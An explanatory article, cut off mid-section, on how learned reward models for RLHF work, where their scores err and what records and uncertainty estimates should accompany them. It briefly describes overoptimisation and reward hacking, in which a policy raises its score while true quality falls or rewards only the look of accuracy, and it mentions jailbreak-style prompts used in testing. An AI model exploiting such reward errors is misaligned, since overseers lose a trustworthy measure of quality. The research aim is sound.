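# How learned reward models should be documented and their uncertainty quantified

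## What is a learned reward model, and how can it be wrong?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model, called the policy. Developers train the reward model on comparisons in which people, or AI systems standing in for people, mark the better output. They then adjust the policy so that its outputs score highly. When the judges are human, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a standard step in turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

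A reward model's score stands in for what people want, so an error in the score passes into the policy trained on it. To help themselves and outsiders judge how far to trust the score, developers can keep a reward model record, a document that lists what data went into the model, how labellers judged them and which uses the developers have checked. They can also estimate uncertainty by attaching to each score a measure of how far off it might be. The two practices suit different kinds of error because of how reward models are made.

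### Why developers learn the reward

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the result, for example by comparing the answer to a sum with the known solution or by running code against tests. Nobody has written such a program for tact, clarity or sound advice, although most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models as a way to learn from such "hard-to-specify signals". A proof that passes a correctness check may still be bloated or unreadable, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that such a check does not determine what else to reward or by how much.

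### From judgements to scores

Developers start with a policy that already follows instructions. They give it prompts, sample two or more responses to each, and ask a labeller to compare them. In *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course, Lambert uses the example of a prompt asking why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The labeller picks the first, and the prompt, the two responses and the label make one preference pair.

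Labellers often rank more than two responses at once. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, they ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and nine responses yield 36 pairs. These pairs share a prompt and reuse the same responses. Lambert explains that shuffling them into the dataset as if they were unrelated makes the reward model overfit. The number of pairs in such a dataset therefore overstates how much independent evidence it contains.

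Next comes the fitting. Developers usually take a pretrained language model and attach a small output layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. To connect these numbers with the labels they need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which supposes that every response has a hidden strength and that the chance of preferring response A to response B is A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

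P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all preference pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Minimising this loss amounts to making the observed labels as probable as possible. It is small when the model gives the chosen response a much higher score and grows quickly when the order is wrong:

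| Score of chosen response minus score of rejected response | Predicted chance of that choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |

If two responses score 3 and 2, the difference of 1 gives a predicted 73% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one. Adding 5 to both scores, making them 8 and 7, leaves that chance and the loss unchanged. A score of 8 is neither good nor bad in itself, because nothing in the data fixes the zero point. The added constant can also differ between prompts, since labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. Scores of 8 on a cooking question and 7 on a legal one are therefore no evidence about which response is better.

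### Optimising a policy against the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy unchanged. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on the selected responses, typically drawing 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. If a developer keeps the best response to each prompt, the reward model only has to compare responses to the same prompt, as labellers did. Pooling all the responses and keeping the top scores overall also requires comparisons across prompts, even though the scores have no fixed zero point. Lambert warns that this can favour easy prompts. In his example with five prompts, pooling gives one prompt two of the five places and another none.

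Reinforcement learning changes the policy directly. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this could carry the policy a long way from anything the labellers saw, so the usual objective includes a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference policy, which is the policy before optimisation. The KL divergence measures how much π differs from π_ref. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. The KL coefficient β is the weight on the KL penalty.

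This objective has an exact solution, in which the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, inverts this relation to compute a reward from a trained policy. The ideal policy depends heavily on β. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by 1. With β at 1, the ideal policy favours the higher-scoring response by 2.7 to 1, which matches the 73% of labellers that the Bradley–Terry model predicts would prefer it. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. The policy then almost always chooses the higher-scoring response, even though the model predicts that about a quarter of labellers would prefer the other one. If the score difference was a mistake, the policy repeats that mistake almost every time.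 Researchers call it overoptimisation when a policy raises the score past the point where true quality stops improving.

The reward model also becomes less reliable as optimisation shifts the policy towards unfamiliar responses, because it has to extrapolate. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so any finite dataset covers only a tiny fraction of them.

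### The forms in use in 2026

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number without giving reasons. Related models for reasoning tasks include outcome reward models, which estimate the chance that a solution ends in the right answer, and process reward models, which score each step. Both train on correctness labels and don't need paired comparisons.

Developers can also have a language model judge in words. They show it the prompt and both responses, ask for an explanation and use its verdict as the reward. A widely used prompt for such judges, which Lambert reproduces, tells the model to disregard the order and length of the responses. Developers can also train language models specifically to judge. Lambert writes that these tend to score lower than scalar models on benchmarks, but that assessment is based on work from 2024 and 2025, and researchers have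 since turned more attention to models that generate text. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) compares its own reward model with seven strong ones, of which six generate text and one is scalar. Judges vary widely in accuracy. Averaged over five benchmarks in the same paper, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better response 86.4% of the time, while DeepSeek-GRM-16B, a smaller model trained to judge, did so 65.2% of the time.

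The form with the most new work is scoring against a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good response. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model writes the rubric for a given prompt, another decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. For example, the rubric for a question about a medicine might have three criteria: the dose is right (weight 3), the response warns about interactions (weight 2), and the language is plain (weight 1). A response that gives the right dose in plain language but doesn't warn about interactions scores (3 + 1)/6, or 0.67. Other systems combine the two jobs. The judge in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes its own rubric and then gives its verdict in the same answer.

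In a small experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on four-fifths of a set of 402 prompts, which had an average of 7.4 expert-chosen criteria each. One of Google's Gemini models judged the responses, at a cost of about $12 for fifty training steps. The average rubric score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. The KL divergence stayed below 0.003, so the policy had hardly changed from its starting point.

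Rubrics are easier to inspect than a bare number, which helps anyone documenting a reward model, but a person or model still has to guess at the right criteria and weights. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, observe that a rubric's wording and formatting can change the scores, and that methods that write a rubric for each prompt generally settle on one without measuring their uncertainty about it. Rubrics can also be wrong. The system in *C2* (2026) first classifies a rubric as helpful or misleading, and judges the responses without it if it is misleading.

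An off-the-shelf language model with a judging prompt fills the same role in training as a reward model and can go wrong in the same ways. It is not strictly a reward model, because nobody trained it on judgements for that purpose.

### Three sources of error

Suppose ten labellers compare two responses, A and B, and seven prefer A. The best estimate is that 70% of all such labellers would prefer A, but a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 40% to 89%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a score difference between −0.4 and 2.1, so A may not deserve the higher score. This uncertainty, which comes from limited data, is called epistemic. If 700 of 1,000 labellers prefer A, the interval shrinks to between 67% and 73%, and the score difference to between 0.7 and 1.0. Real datasets seldom have many votes on one pair, so a reward model has to generalise from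 similar prompts. Its epistemic uncertainty is therefore largest where similar prompts are scarce, such as legal questions in a language that few of the labellers read.

Out of a thousand people, 300 vote for B, perhaps because they like a shorter answer or because some of them clicked carelessly. A thousand more votes of the same kind would leave the split about the same. This variation in labels is called aleatoric uncertainty.

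A predicted preference of 70% can reflect either cause, and *RewardUQ* separates them with the standard decomposition. The total variance of a label is the variance of the predicted probability across all the reward models that fit the data plus the average label variance within each model. If two reward models fit equally well, and one predicts 90% for A and the other 50%, their average is 70% and the total variance is 0.21, of which 0.04 is epistemic (the models disagree) and 0.17 is aleatoric. If both models had predicted 70%, the total would still be 0.21, but all of it would be aleatoric, so more labels would be worth buying only in the first case.

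Now suppose that A is the longer response and contains a factual error that the labellers had no time to check. They preferred it because it looked thorough. The reward model fits their choices well and gives A the higher score, but people wanted a correct answer, so the score is a wrong measure of what they want. This is misspecification, which is error from a wrong assumption about how people's judgements relate to what they want. AI labellers introduce other forms of this error. Pan and colleagues list preferences for text that the judging model itself produced and for whichever response comes in a certain position.

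The variance decomposition does not account for misspecification. *RewardUQ* states that its calculation assumes a fixed reward function behind the labels, with the Bradley–Terry model accounting for all the noise. Both terms of the sum rely on that assumption, and neither grows to reflect the error if it is false.

Some failures of the assumption can be detected from the labels. If labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the score difference is about 1 for each pair, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they did so only 60% of the time, that would show that one score per response is too simple. This kind of test can't detect the unchecked factual error, because labels produced under the same time pressure would agree with one another and with the model.

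An uncertainty estimate is therefore mainly a tool for detecting epistemic error. The common method is to train an ensemble of reward models for the same task and treat their disagreement as uncertainty, since they should differ on prompts that the training data covers thinly. An estimate can also capture aleatoric uncertainty if the developers model it, and does so more reliably when several people have labelled the same pair. It does not reveal a bias that every model in the ensemble has learned from the same labels. In the example of the long response with the error in it, all the models would rank A first, and the estimated uncertainty would be low.

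A record can show roughly where data are thin, by listing topics, languages and numbers of labels, but it cannot quantify the uncertainty about a particular response. It shows aleatoric variation directly if it keeps the individual votes, but developers often discard them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several AI models grade each criterion and the training data retain only the median grade. This makes the label more stable but removes the disagreement. The record is the main defence against misspecification. A reader who learns that labellers had two minutes per pair and no reference material can see that the labels may reward the appearance of accuracy. Measuring the resulting error takes other evidence, such as the judgement of a subject expert with time to check the facts.

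## What should be recorded about the preference data and how it was labelled?

A finished preference dataset usually contains only the preference pairs, which don't show what instructions the labellers were given or how many pairs the developers discarded because the labellers disagreed. Developers have to record these details while they make the data. The table lists the items roughly in the order they arise. The percentages are from *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which counted how often researchers in natural language processing (NLP) report most of these items.

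| Item | What to write down | Tasks reporting it, 2018–2021 | Tasks reporting it, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Source, topics, languages, any rewriting | not covered | not covered |
| Responses | Models and versions, settings, any pre-selection | not covered | not covered |
| Recruitment | Crowdworkers, staff, students or the authors themselves | 87% | 92% |
| Expertise | Knowledge relevant to the task | 86% | 87% |
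| Language | Proficiency in the language of the data | 18% | 26% |
| Training | Practice rounds and the standard for passing them | 13% | 21% |
| Pay | Whether labellers received any | 37% | 63% |
| Pay rate | The exact amount, per hour or per item | 18% | 32% |
| Instructions | Full text, complete enough for someone to repeat the work | 20% | 40% |
| Number of labellers | Total across the task | 49% | 68% |
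| Labels per item | How many people judged each pair | 69% | 63% |
| Agreement | The statistic, its value and the categories behind it | 34% | 42% |
| Filtering | What the developers removed, how much and why | 28% | 24% |
| Merging | The rule that turns several votes into one label | 23% | 24% |

Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers from six Association for Computational Linguistics venues for 34 phrases such as "human evaluation". Their final set had 1,603 papers describing 2,667 annotation tasks, where a task means one set of instructions applied to one set of data. They used Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro to read each paper and fill in a form with 26 categories. To check its answers, people filled in the same form for 72 tasks from 41 other papers, with at least two people per paper, and then resolved their disagreements. Gemini matched the resolved answers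 79.9% of the time, while two people working separately matched each other 79.2% of the time.

The percentages are rough. Only 353 of the 2,667 tasks involved comparing or ranking items, and the sample consists of research papers, not the internal documents of companies that train reward models. The search also favoured papers that mention human judgement in the title or abstract, so the true rates may be lower. The figures for agreement and merging include tasks with a single labeller per item, where neither applies. The figure for expertise is an overstatement because it includes the roughly 40% of tasks that Gemini classed as needing no special knowledge. Authors described what their labellers knew for about 47% of tasks.

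Researchers usually report who did the work and how much there was, but much less often how they prepared the labellers or handled disagreement. They also report less when people judge model outputs than when people build a dataset, although judging outputs is closer to what labellers do for a reward model. Reporting improved steadily until about 2022, when the association introduced a checklist for authors, and more slowly afterwards.

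### Prompts and responses

A reward model is least reliable on kinds of prompt it has seldom seen, so a reader needs to know whether the prompts came from users, paid writers or a program, and what they were about. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) found that the same feature could make labellers more likely to choose a response in one dataset and less likely in another. They used a language model to identify pairs in which one response put neutrality ahead of information. Such pairs made up 46% of PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, and labellers chose the more neutral response in 58% of them. In Chatbot Arena, where users type whatever they like, such pairs made up 10% of the data, and labellers chose the more neutral response in only 41% of them. Different people labelled the two datasets, so the prompts may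 not explain the whole difference. But a developer who trained a reward model on PRISM and used it for everyday questions could reward evasive answers.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, describe how their questions were produced. They collected judgements on pairs of long research reports, written by AI systems that search the web, for over 5,000 questions. A program sampled chains of linked entities from a graph built from web pages, a language model turned each chain into a question, and GPT-5 reworded some of the questions to sound more natural. From this description, readers can see that no user asked these questions and decide how much that matters for the intended use.

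The responses matter because labellers can only express a preference about something that differs between the responses they compare. If every response in a dataset is polite, the labels contain no information about politeness. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the ones its labellers express.

Pre-selection narrows the range further. Lv and colleagues generated several reports per question with DeepSeek V3.1 and Tongyi-DeepResearch, removed those with evident factual errors or disorganised citations, and kept the two best. They reasoned, soundly, that pairs with an obvious winner provide little information about fine distinctions. But the resulting data contain few plainly bad reports, so a model trained on them has little basis for scoring one. Responses can also go out of date as the policy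 changes, so developers should date them and name the exact model versions.

### The labellers

A reward model reflects the knowledge and tastes of the people who labelled its preference data. Findeis and colleagues studied two groups of PRISM labellers, born in different regions, whose preferences earlier work had found to be unusual. One group seemed to favour concise responses, while the other often favoured more detailed ones. Rules extracted from one group's choices predicted those choices well but the other group's poorly. The samples were small (30 pairs and 80 pairs) and the researchers held none back for testing, so the results are weak evidence about the regions. They do show that a record that lists only "human labellers" omits something that can change the scores.

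Annotator recruitment has also changed enough that readers can't assume how it was done. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, the share of tasks that relied on crowdworkers fell from 47% in 2018–2021 to 25% in 2022–2025, while the share that used another named group, such as students or hired experts, rose from 32% to 53%. In about a tenth of the recent tasks, the researchers labelled the data themselves, knowing which result they hoped for.

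Lv and colleagues recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree and interviewed them to check that they could read long analytical texts critically in Chinese and English. Each then judged 20 practice pairs and had to match the authors' agreed answers on at least 80% of them. Recording the number of practice pairs as well as the pass mark is useful because a score on only 20 pairs is imprecise. Someone whose long-run rate of agreement with the authors is 70% has about a one in four chance of passing, and someone whose rate is exactly 80% fails more than a third of the time. A test like this also selects people who share the authors' judgement, so later agreement among them is partly a result of the selection.

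Pay affects how carefully people read. Lv and colleagues paid per pair, which rewards speed. To limit this, they set the rate so that someone taking the expected reading time would earn more than the local minimum hourly wage. They also suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, flagged any pair judged in under three minutes, and limited each person to 30 pairs a day. A reader told only that the labellers were "paid experts" would not know whether such limits existed.

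### Instructions, criteria and tie-breaks

The instructions are the closest thing a dataset has to a definition of "better", so the record should include their full text. Lv and colleagues publish theirs. They ask for an overall judgement based on four criteria, with signs of success and failure for each:

- alignment: whether the report answers the question that was asked;
- usefulness: whether it gives concrete, checkable information;
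- completeness: whether it covers what a knowledgeable reader would expect;
- coherence: whether it is organised and consistent.

When the criteria conflict, labellers apply them in that order. If one report is very well organised but answers an easier question than the one asked, they choose the other. Labellers must choose one of the two, because allowing ties in pilot studies made the borderline pairs the noisiest part of the data. They also give a reason in one to three sentences. The instructions warn against rewarding length, heavy formatting or the number of citations, and the software hides which model wrote each report and randomises the order in which the reports appear.

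Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that developers often leave the labelling criteria open on purpose, particularly with expert labellers, and expect the reward model to learn them implicitly from the choices. They examined what such a model could learn about citations in answers to scientific questions, using SciArena, which has 12,249 usable comparisons judged by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA, which has only 169 comparisons.

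Their method extends the Bradley–Terry model. Instead of a single hidden score, the chance of choosing response A depends on several measured differences between the responses:

log-odds(A chosen) = b₁ · (difference in citation diversity) + b₂ · (difference in citation count) + … + adjustments for groups such as question type.

The other differences include length and the amount of content not found in the other response. Citation diversity is the entropy of the cited sources, so eight citations of one paper give a diversity of 0, two citations each of four papers give 2, and one citation each of eight papers gives 3. The fitted equation shows how the chance of winning changes with one feature while the others stay fixed.

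In SciArena, people preferred responses with a wider spread of sources but fewer citations overall. A one-standard-deviation increase in a response's advantage in source diversity made it 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while the same increase for number of citations made it 3.5 points less likely to win. In ResearchQA, the effects were in the same direction but larger, at 11.7 and −6.5 points. Labellers there also penalised mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list, by 10.1 points.

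A reward model trained on these choices could therefore learn to penalise citations. But these findings are correlations, and answers with many citations may have lost for some other reason that the equation omits. The ResearchQA figures are especially uncertain because every pair compares the same two models, so a general preference for one model's answers could look like a preference for any feature common in them. This may explain why length raised the chance of winning by 21.4 points in ResearchQA but had no reliable effect in SciArena. Hou and colleagues recommend giving labellers explicit criteria for citations and tools that make cited passages easier to check.

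### Labels per item and agreement

With one label per pair, developers cannot measure disagreement between labellers. More labels also make the majority label more likely to match what most labellers would prefer. If 70% of all suitable labellers would prefer response A, a single label favours A 70% of the time, a majority of three 78%, and a majority of five 84%. Even so, the number of labels per pair is one of the few items in the audit that researchers now report less often than they used to.

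Agreement between labellers is harder to interpret than it looks, because two people who toss coins will agree on half of all forced choices. Chance-corrected statistics subtract this baseline. For two labellers the usual one is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each chose labels at random but used each label as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

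Suppose two labellers compare a new model with an old one on 100 prompts. They both prefer the new model on 80 prompts and disagree on the other 20, with each labeller preferring the old model on ten of those. Observed agreement is 80%, but each labeller chose the new model 90 times, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11. The labellers agree that the new model is generally better, but not on which prompts are exceptions.

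If the same 100 judgements are recorded as "left" or "right", with the models placed on either side at random, each labeller picks the left response about half the time. Chance agreement therefore drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.60. The first calculation measures whether the labellers agree beyond their overall preference for one model, while this one measures whether they agree more often than they would by tossing coins. A kappa for preference pairs should therefore be reported with the categories used and the raw agreement.

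The same effect appeared in the audit itself, where Kunilovskaya and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that compares observed with expected disagreement and can handle any number of labellers. Two people agreed on 88.7% of tasks when judging whether a paper reported its labellers' country of origin, yet alpha was −0.05. Hardly any papers report country of origin, so two people who almost always answer "no" will agree often without showing that they can recognise a "yes".

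For three or more labellers, Fleiss' kappa uses the share of labeller pairs that agree. Lv and colleagues review any batch where it falls below 0.4. When sides are randomised, a kappa of 0.4 means that 70% of labeller pairs agree. With three labellers per item, all three then agree on about 55% of items. In Haber and colleagues' (2023) dataset of online attacks, which Kunilovskaya and colleagues present as an example of thorough reporting, the three labellers were unanimous on 49.4% of comments and kappa was 0.314. A threshold of 0.4 catches batches with very low agreement but still lets through a great deal of disagreement. Agreement statistics can't be used to tell whether that disagreement comes from carelessness or from a real difference in what people want.

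Developers can also check labellers against known answers. Lv and colleagues draw 5% of the pairs in each batch from the practice set, and pause any labeller whose accuracy on these drops below 80% "across a sliding window of 50 items". If the window means 50 pairs with known answers, the average labeller would have seen only about 47 of them in the whole project. If it means 50 pairs of any kind, only two or three of them would have known answers. The protocol is careful, but readers can't tell how strict this check was without another sentence specifying which pairs the window counts.

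### What was filtered out, and how the votes were merged

Filtering changes what the remaining data represent. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students wrote criteria for each prompt and labelled the pairs. The researchers then discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid, and a further 15% because the labellers' preferences conflicted. They removed 38% in total if both percentages refer to the original items, or about 35% if the second refers to the items left after the first cut.

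Removing invalid criteria corrects mistakes, but removing conflicting preferences takes out the cases that people found hardest to decide. Accuracy on the remaining items is therefore weak evidence of how a reward model handles such cases. Jin and colleagues report separate figures for the two kinds of removal, so readers can tell these effects apart. If developers also keep the discarded items and record the reason for each, others can test whether the filtering changed the result.

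Merging then reduces several votes to one label, usually by majority. A unanimous vote and a two-to-one split produce the same label, and the standard loss weights them equally. Lv and colleagues take the majority across at least three votes and discard any pair that still has none after a fourth person judges it. But three people who must each choose one of two reports always produce a majority, so the rule only makes sense if something else, such as low confidence, brings in the fourth person. The protocol should state what does, because this determines which pairs can split two to two and be discarded.

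The safest approach is to keep every vote, with an anonymous code for each labeller, and to publish the merging rule with them so that later users can merge the votes differently. Keeping the votes is rare in NLP research, where only 14 of the 2,667 tasks in the audit kept the distribution of votes as the label.

### When the labeller is an AI system

Most of the same items apply to AI labellers, with a few additions. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend recording the exact model and version, the prompt and decision rules, how the system handles long inputs, the sampling settings, and how the output was validated. The sampling settings include temperature, which controls how much the output varies between runs. Lv and colleagues, who used Qwen3-235B-A22B to score reports against rubrics during training, give a temperature of 0.3 along with the other settings.

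In the evidence from Hou and colleagues, the choice of judge model matters most. They gave four open-weight judges the same SciArena pairs and the same prompt. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered a response's chance of winning by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic-70B and by 2.1 points with Llama3.3-70B. It had no reliable effect with the other two. In ResearchQA, Llama, Gemma and Qwen favoured longer responses, while Skywork, the only one trained as a reward model, did not. None of the four showed people's strong dislike of mismatched citations. Recording only "labelled by an LLM" would have hidden these differences, although the particular biases may not carry over to newer models, since these four date from 2024 and 2025.

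The prompt had a smaller effect. When Hou and colleagues told the judges to reason step by step before answering, at least 84% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same. Adding an instruction about length left at least 97% unchanged. A change in up to 16% of labels still justifies storing the exact prompt. Hou and colleagues also ran every pair in both orders to control for a preference for the first or second position, and developers should record whether they did the same.

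The record should also state what the labellers could look up. In both datasets, the human labellers had access to the cited sources, but the AI judges did not. Hou and colleagues tested how this affected the judges by altering the reference lists in ResearchQA. Replacing the publication years with wrong past years reduced the judges' preference for a response more than replacing them with future years did, even though a future date is obviously impossible. The judges were reacting to how the references looked, and it is unclear how far they were assessing whether the references were valid.

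A check against people should report more than an overall figure. Gemini's average alpha in the audit, 0.606, was slightly above the 0.585 between two people, but it was lower than theirs on a paper's topic (0.29 against 0.68) and on how the labellers were recruited (0.38 against 0.52). Checks by other AI systems are weaker evidence. For part of their training data, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o write a preference that favoured one of two responses, together with the matching label, and used three other models to verify that the preference and label were consistent. This catches slips, but not errors that all four models share.

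### Recovering what a dataset rewards

Many existing datasets lack most of this information, and even complete instructions don't show what the labellers actually did. Researchers have developed ways to infer it from the labels.

Inverse Constitutional AI takes its name from constitutional AI, a technique in which a language model judges responses according to a written list of principles. Findeis and colleagues run the process backwards and look for the short list that best reproduces labels that already exist:

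1. A language model sees each pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups similar principles.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the program counts how often the result matches the label.
5. The program drops principles that don't help, or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and keeps the best few.

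To test the list, researchers check whether a language model that follows it can predict labels the model hasn't seen. Ordinary preferences make this test uninformative, because the model already shares them. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed human labels from the AlpacaEval dataset, so that the worse response counted as the better one. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without a list, 66% with a list derived from 65 pairs, and 61% with a list derived from 324 pairs. Both lists captured something about the labels, but GPT-4o still got more than a third of them wrong.

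They also searched for unwanted preferences in about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. Labellers chose the response that was "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" in 57% of the relevant pairs in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. When only one response had a numbered list, they chose it 73% of the time in AlpacaEval and 72% in PRISM. A developer who tells labellers to ignore length and formatting can use figures like these to check whether the labellers complied.

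Movva and colleagues start with a sparse autoencoder rather than by asking a language model for explanations. This network represents each text as a small number of active features drawn from a large set, and the features are usually simple enough to describe in words. They then look for the features that predict the labels. Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of the predictive signal that black-box models could find. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* (2025), which describes a very similar method, reports that five to ten features accounted for much of the signal in six datasets. Signal here means improvement over guessing. If a black-box model predicts 70% of labels correctly, against 50% by guessing, then features that reach 62% account for most of the signal but still get 38% of the labels wrong.

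Both methods find features that correlate with the labellers' choices, but those features may not be the reasons for the choices. For example, labellers may have chosen long responses because they contained more correct facts. Findeis and colleagues also point out that several different lists can explain the same data equally well. Rare criteria are easy to miss. If 3% of the pairs in a dataset concern drug doses and the labellers always chose the safe dose, the default 10% cut-off would remove that principle from the list, even though it may be the most important thing the labellers knew. Recording the original instructions would preserve the principle if they mention safe doses.

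## What does a single score hide about the people who judged?

Suppose two groups of ten labellers compare responses A and B many times. In the first group, each labeller is unsure and picks A 70% of the time. In the second, seven labellers always pick A and three always pick B. Both groups pick A in 70% of their labels, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both the same score difference, ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

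The standard loss cannot separate a divided group from a hesitant one, because its only inputs are the responses and the label. Averaged over all the labels on this pair, it is

−0.7 · log σ(d) − 0.3 · log σ(−d),

where d is A's score minus B's. It reaches its minimum of 0.61 at d = 0.85 whoever cast the votes. The aleatoric variance is also the same in both groups, but in the hesitant group it lies within each person, while in the divided group it lies between people.

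The difference between the two groups matters once a developer can choose a response for each person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe a game where a player picks a response and then meets a randomly drawn user. Always picking A succeeds 70% of the time with either group. If the player learns who the user is before choosing, success rises to 100% with the divided group but stays at 70% with the hesitant one.

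Agreement between labellers doesn't show which group is hesitant and which is divided. In large populations with these proportions, two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time in either group. But when labellers judge the same pair again, those in the hesitant group repeat their earlier answer only 58% of the time, while those in the divided group always repeat it. Developers therefore need repeated judgements from the same person to distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person.

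### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity, a passing lapse of attention or the criterion the labeller was applying. The paper proves that ordinary training combines hidden contexts according to a voting rule called the Borda count. The learned scores rank responses by their Borda counts, and a response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

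This order can differ from the order of average benefit. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions, and 80% of its users come from high-income families. The chatbot can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, or use the space for something else. The benefits below are invented for illustration.

| Users | Share | Benefit if it mentions the grant | Benefit if it doesn't |
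|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 4 | 5 |
| Low-income | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Average | | 5.2 | 4.0 |

A response that mentions the grant does more good on average. But if users choose the response that benefits them, 80% of the labels will be for the one that leaves the grant out, and the reward model will score the one that mentions it 1.39 lower.

A better algorithm would not solve this, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not by how much. If low-income students gained only 1 from hearing about the grant, every label would stay the same, but the average benefit of mentioning it would fall to 3.4 and leaving it out would be better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from comparisons alone. Ordinary training does recover that ranking when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every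 response. Average benefit is also a debatable target, and the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B in 60% of comparisons. But B always beats C, while A beats C only 60% of the time, so B's average win rate is 70% and A's is 60%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons scores B about 0.3 higher than A and predicts that 58% of labellers prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. The majority could put A on top by falsely reporting that they prefer C to B. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting.

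### Learning a distribution of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to predict a range of scores for each response. In one version the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance of preferring A becomes

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1, this gives 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% when both are 2. The spread represents hidden context, so it would remain even with unlimited data.

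A 2023 test of the method used an Anthropic dataset in which labellers judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The method had detected that the data mixed two criteria, without information about which criterion each label used.

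They also tested prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. For a second version of the method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, the figure was 32% when responses were ranked by their mean score. Ranking by the first percentile instead, which penalises responses with a wide spread of scores, cut it to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

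However, this method learns from the same anonymous labels as ordinary training. The two groups in the opening example would give it identical data, so a wide spread can mean either that people disagree or that they are unsure.

### Labels without a preference behind them

Some labels may not express a preference at all. The conference paper *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies sixty years of survey research to this problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave essentially random answers when they were asked the same political question months apart. He concluded that they had no stable opinion to report. Such answers became known as non-attitudes.

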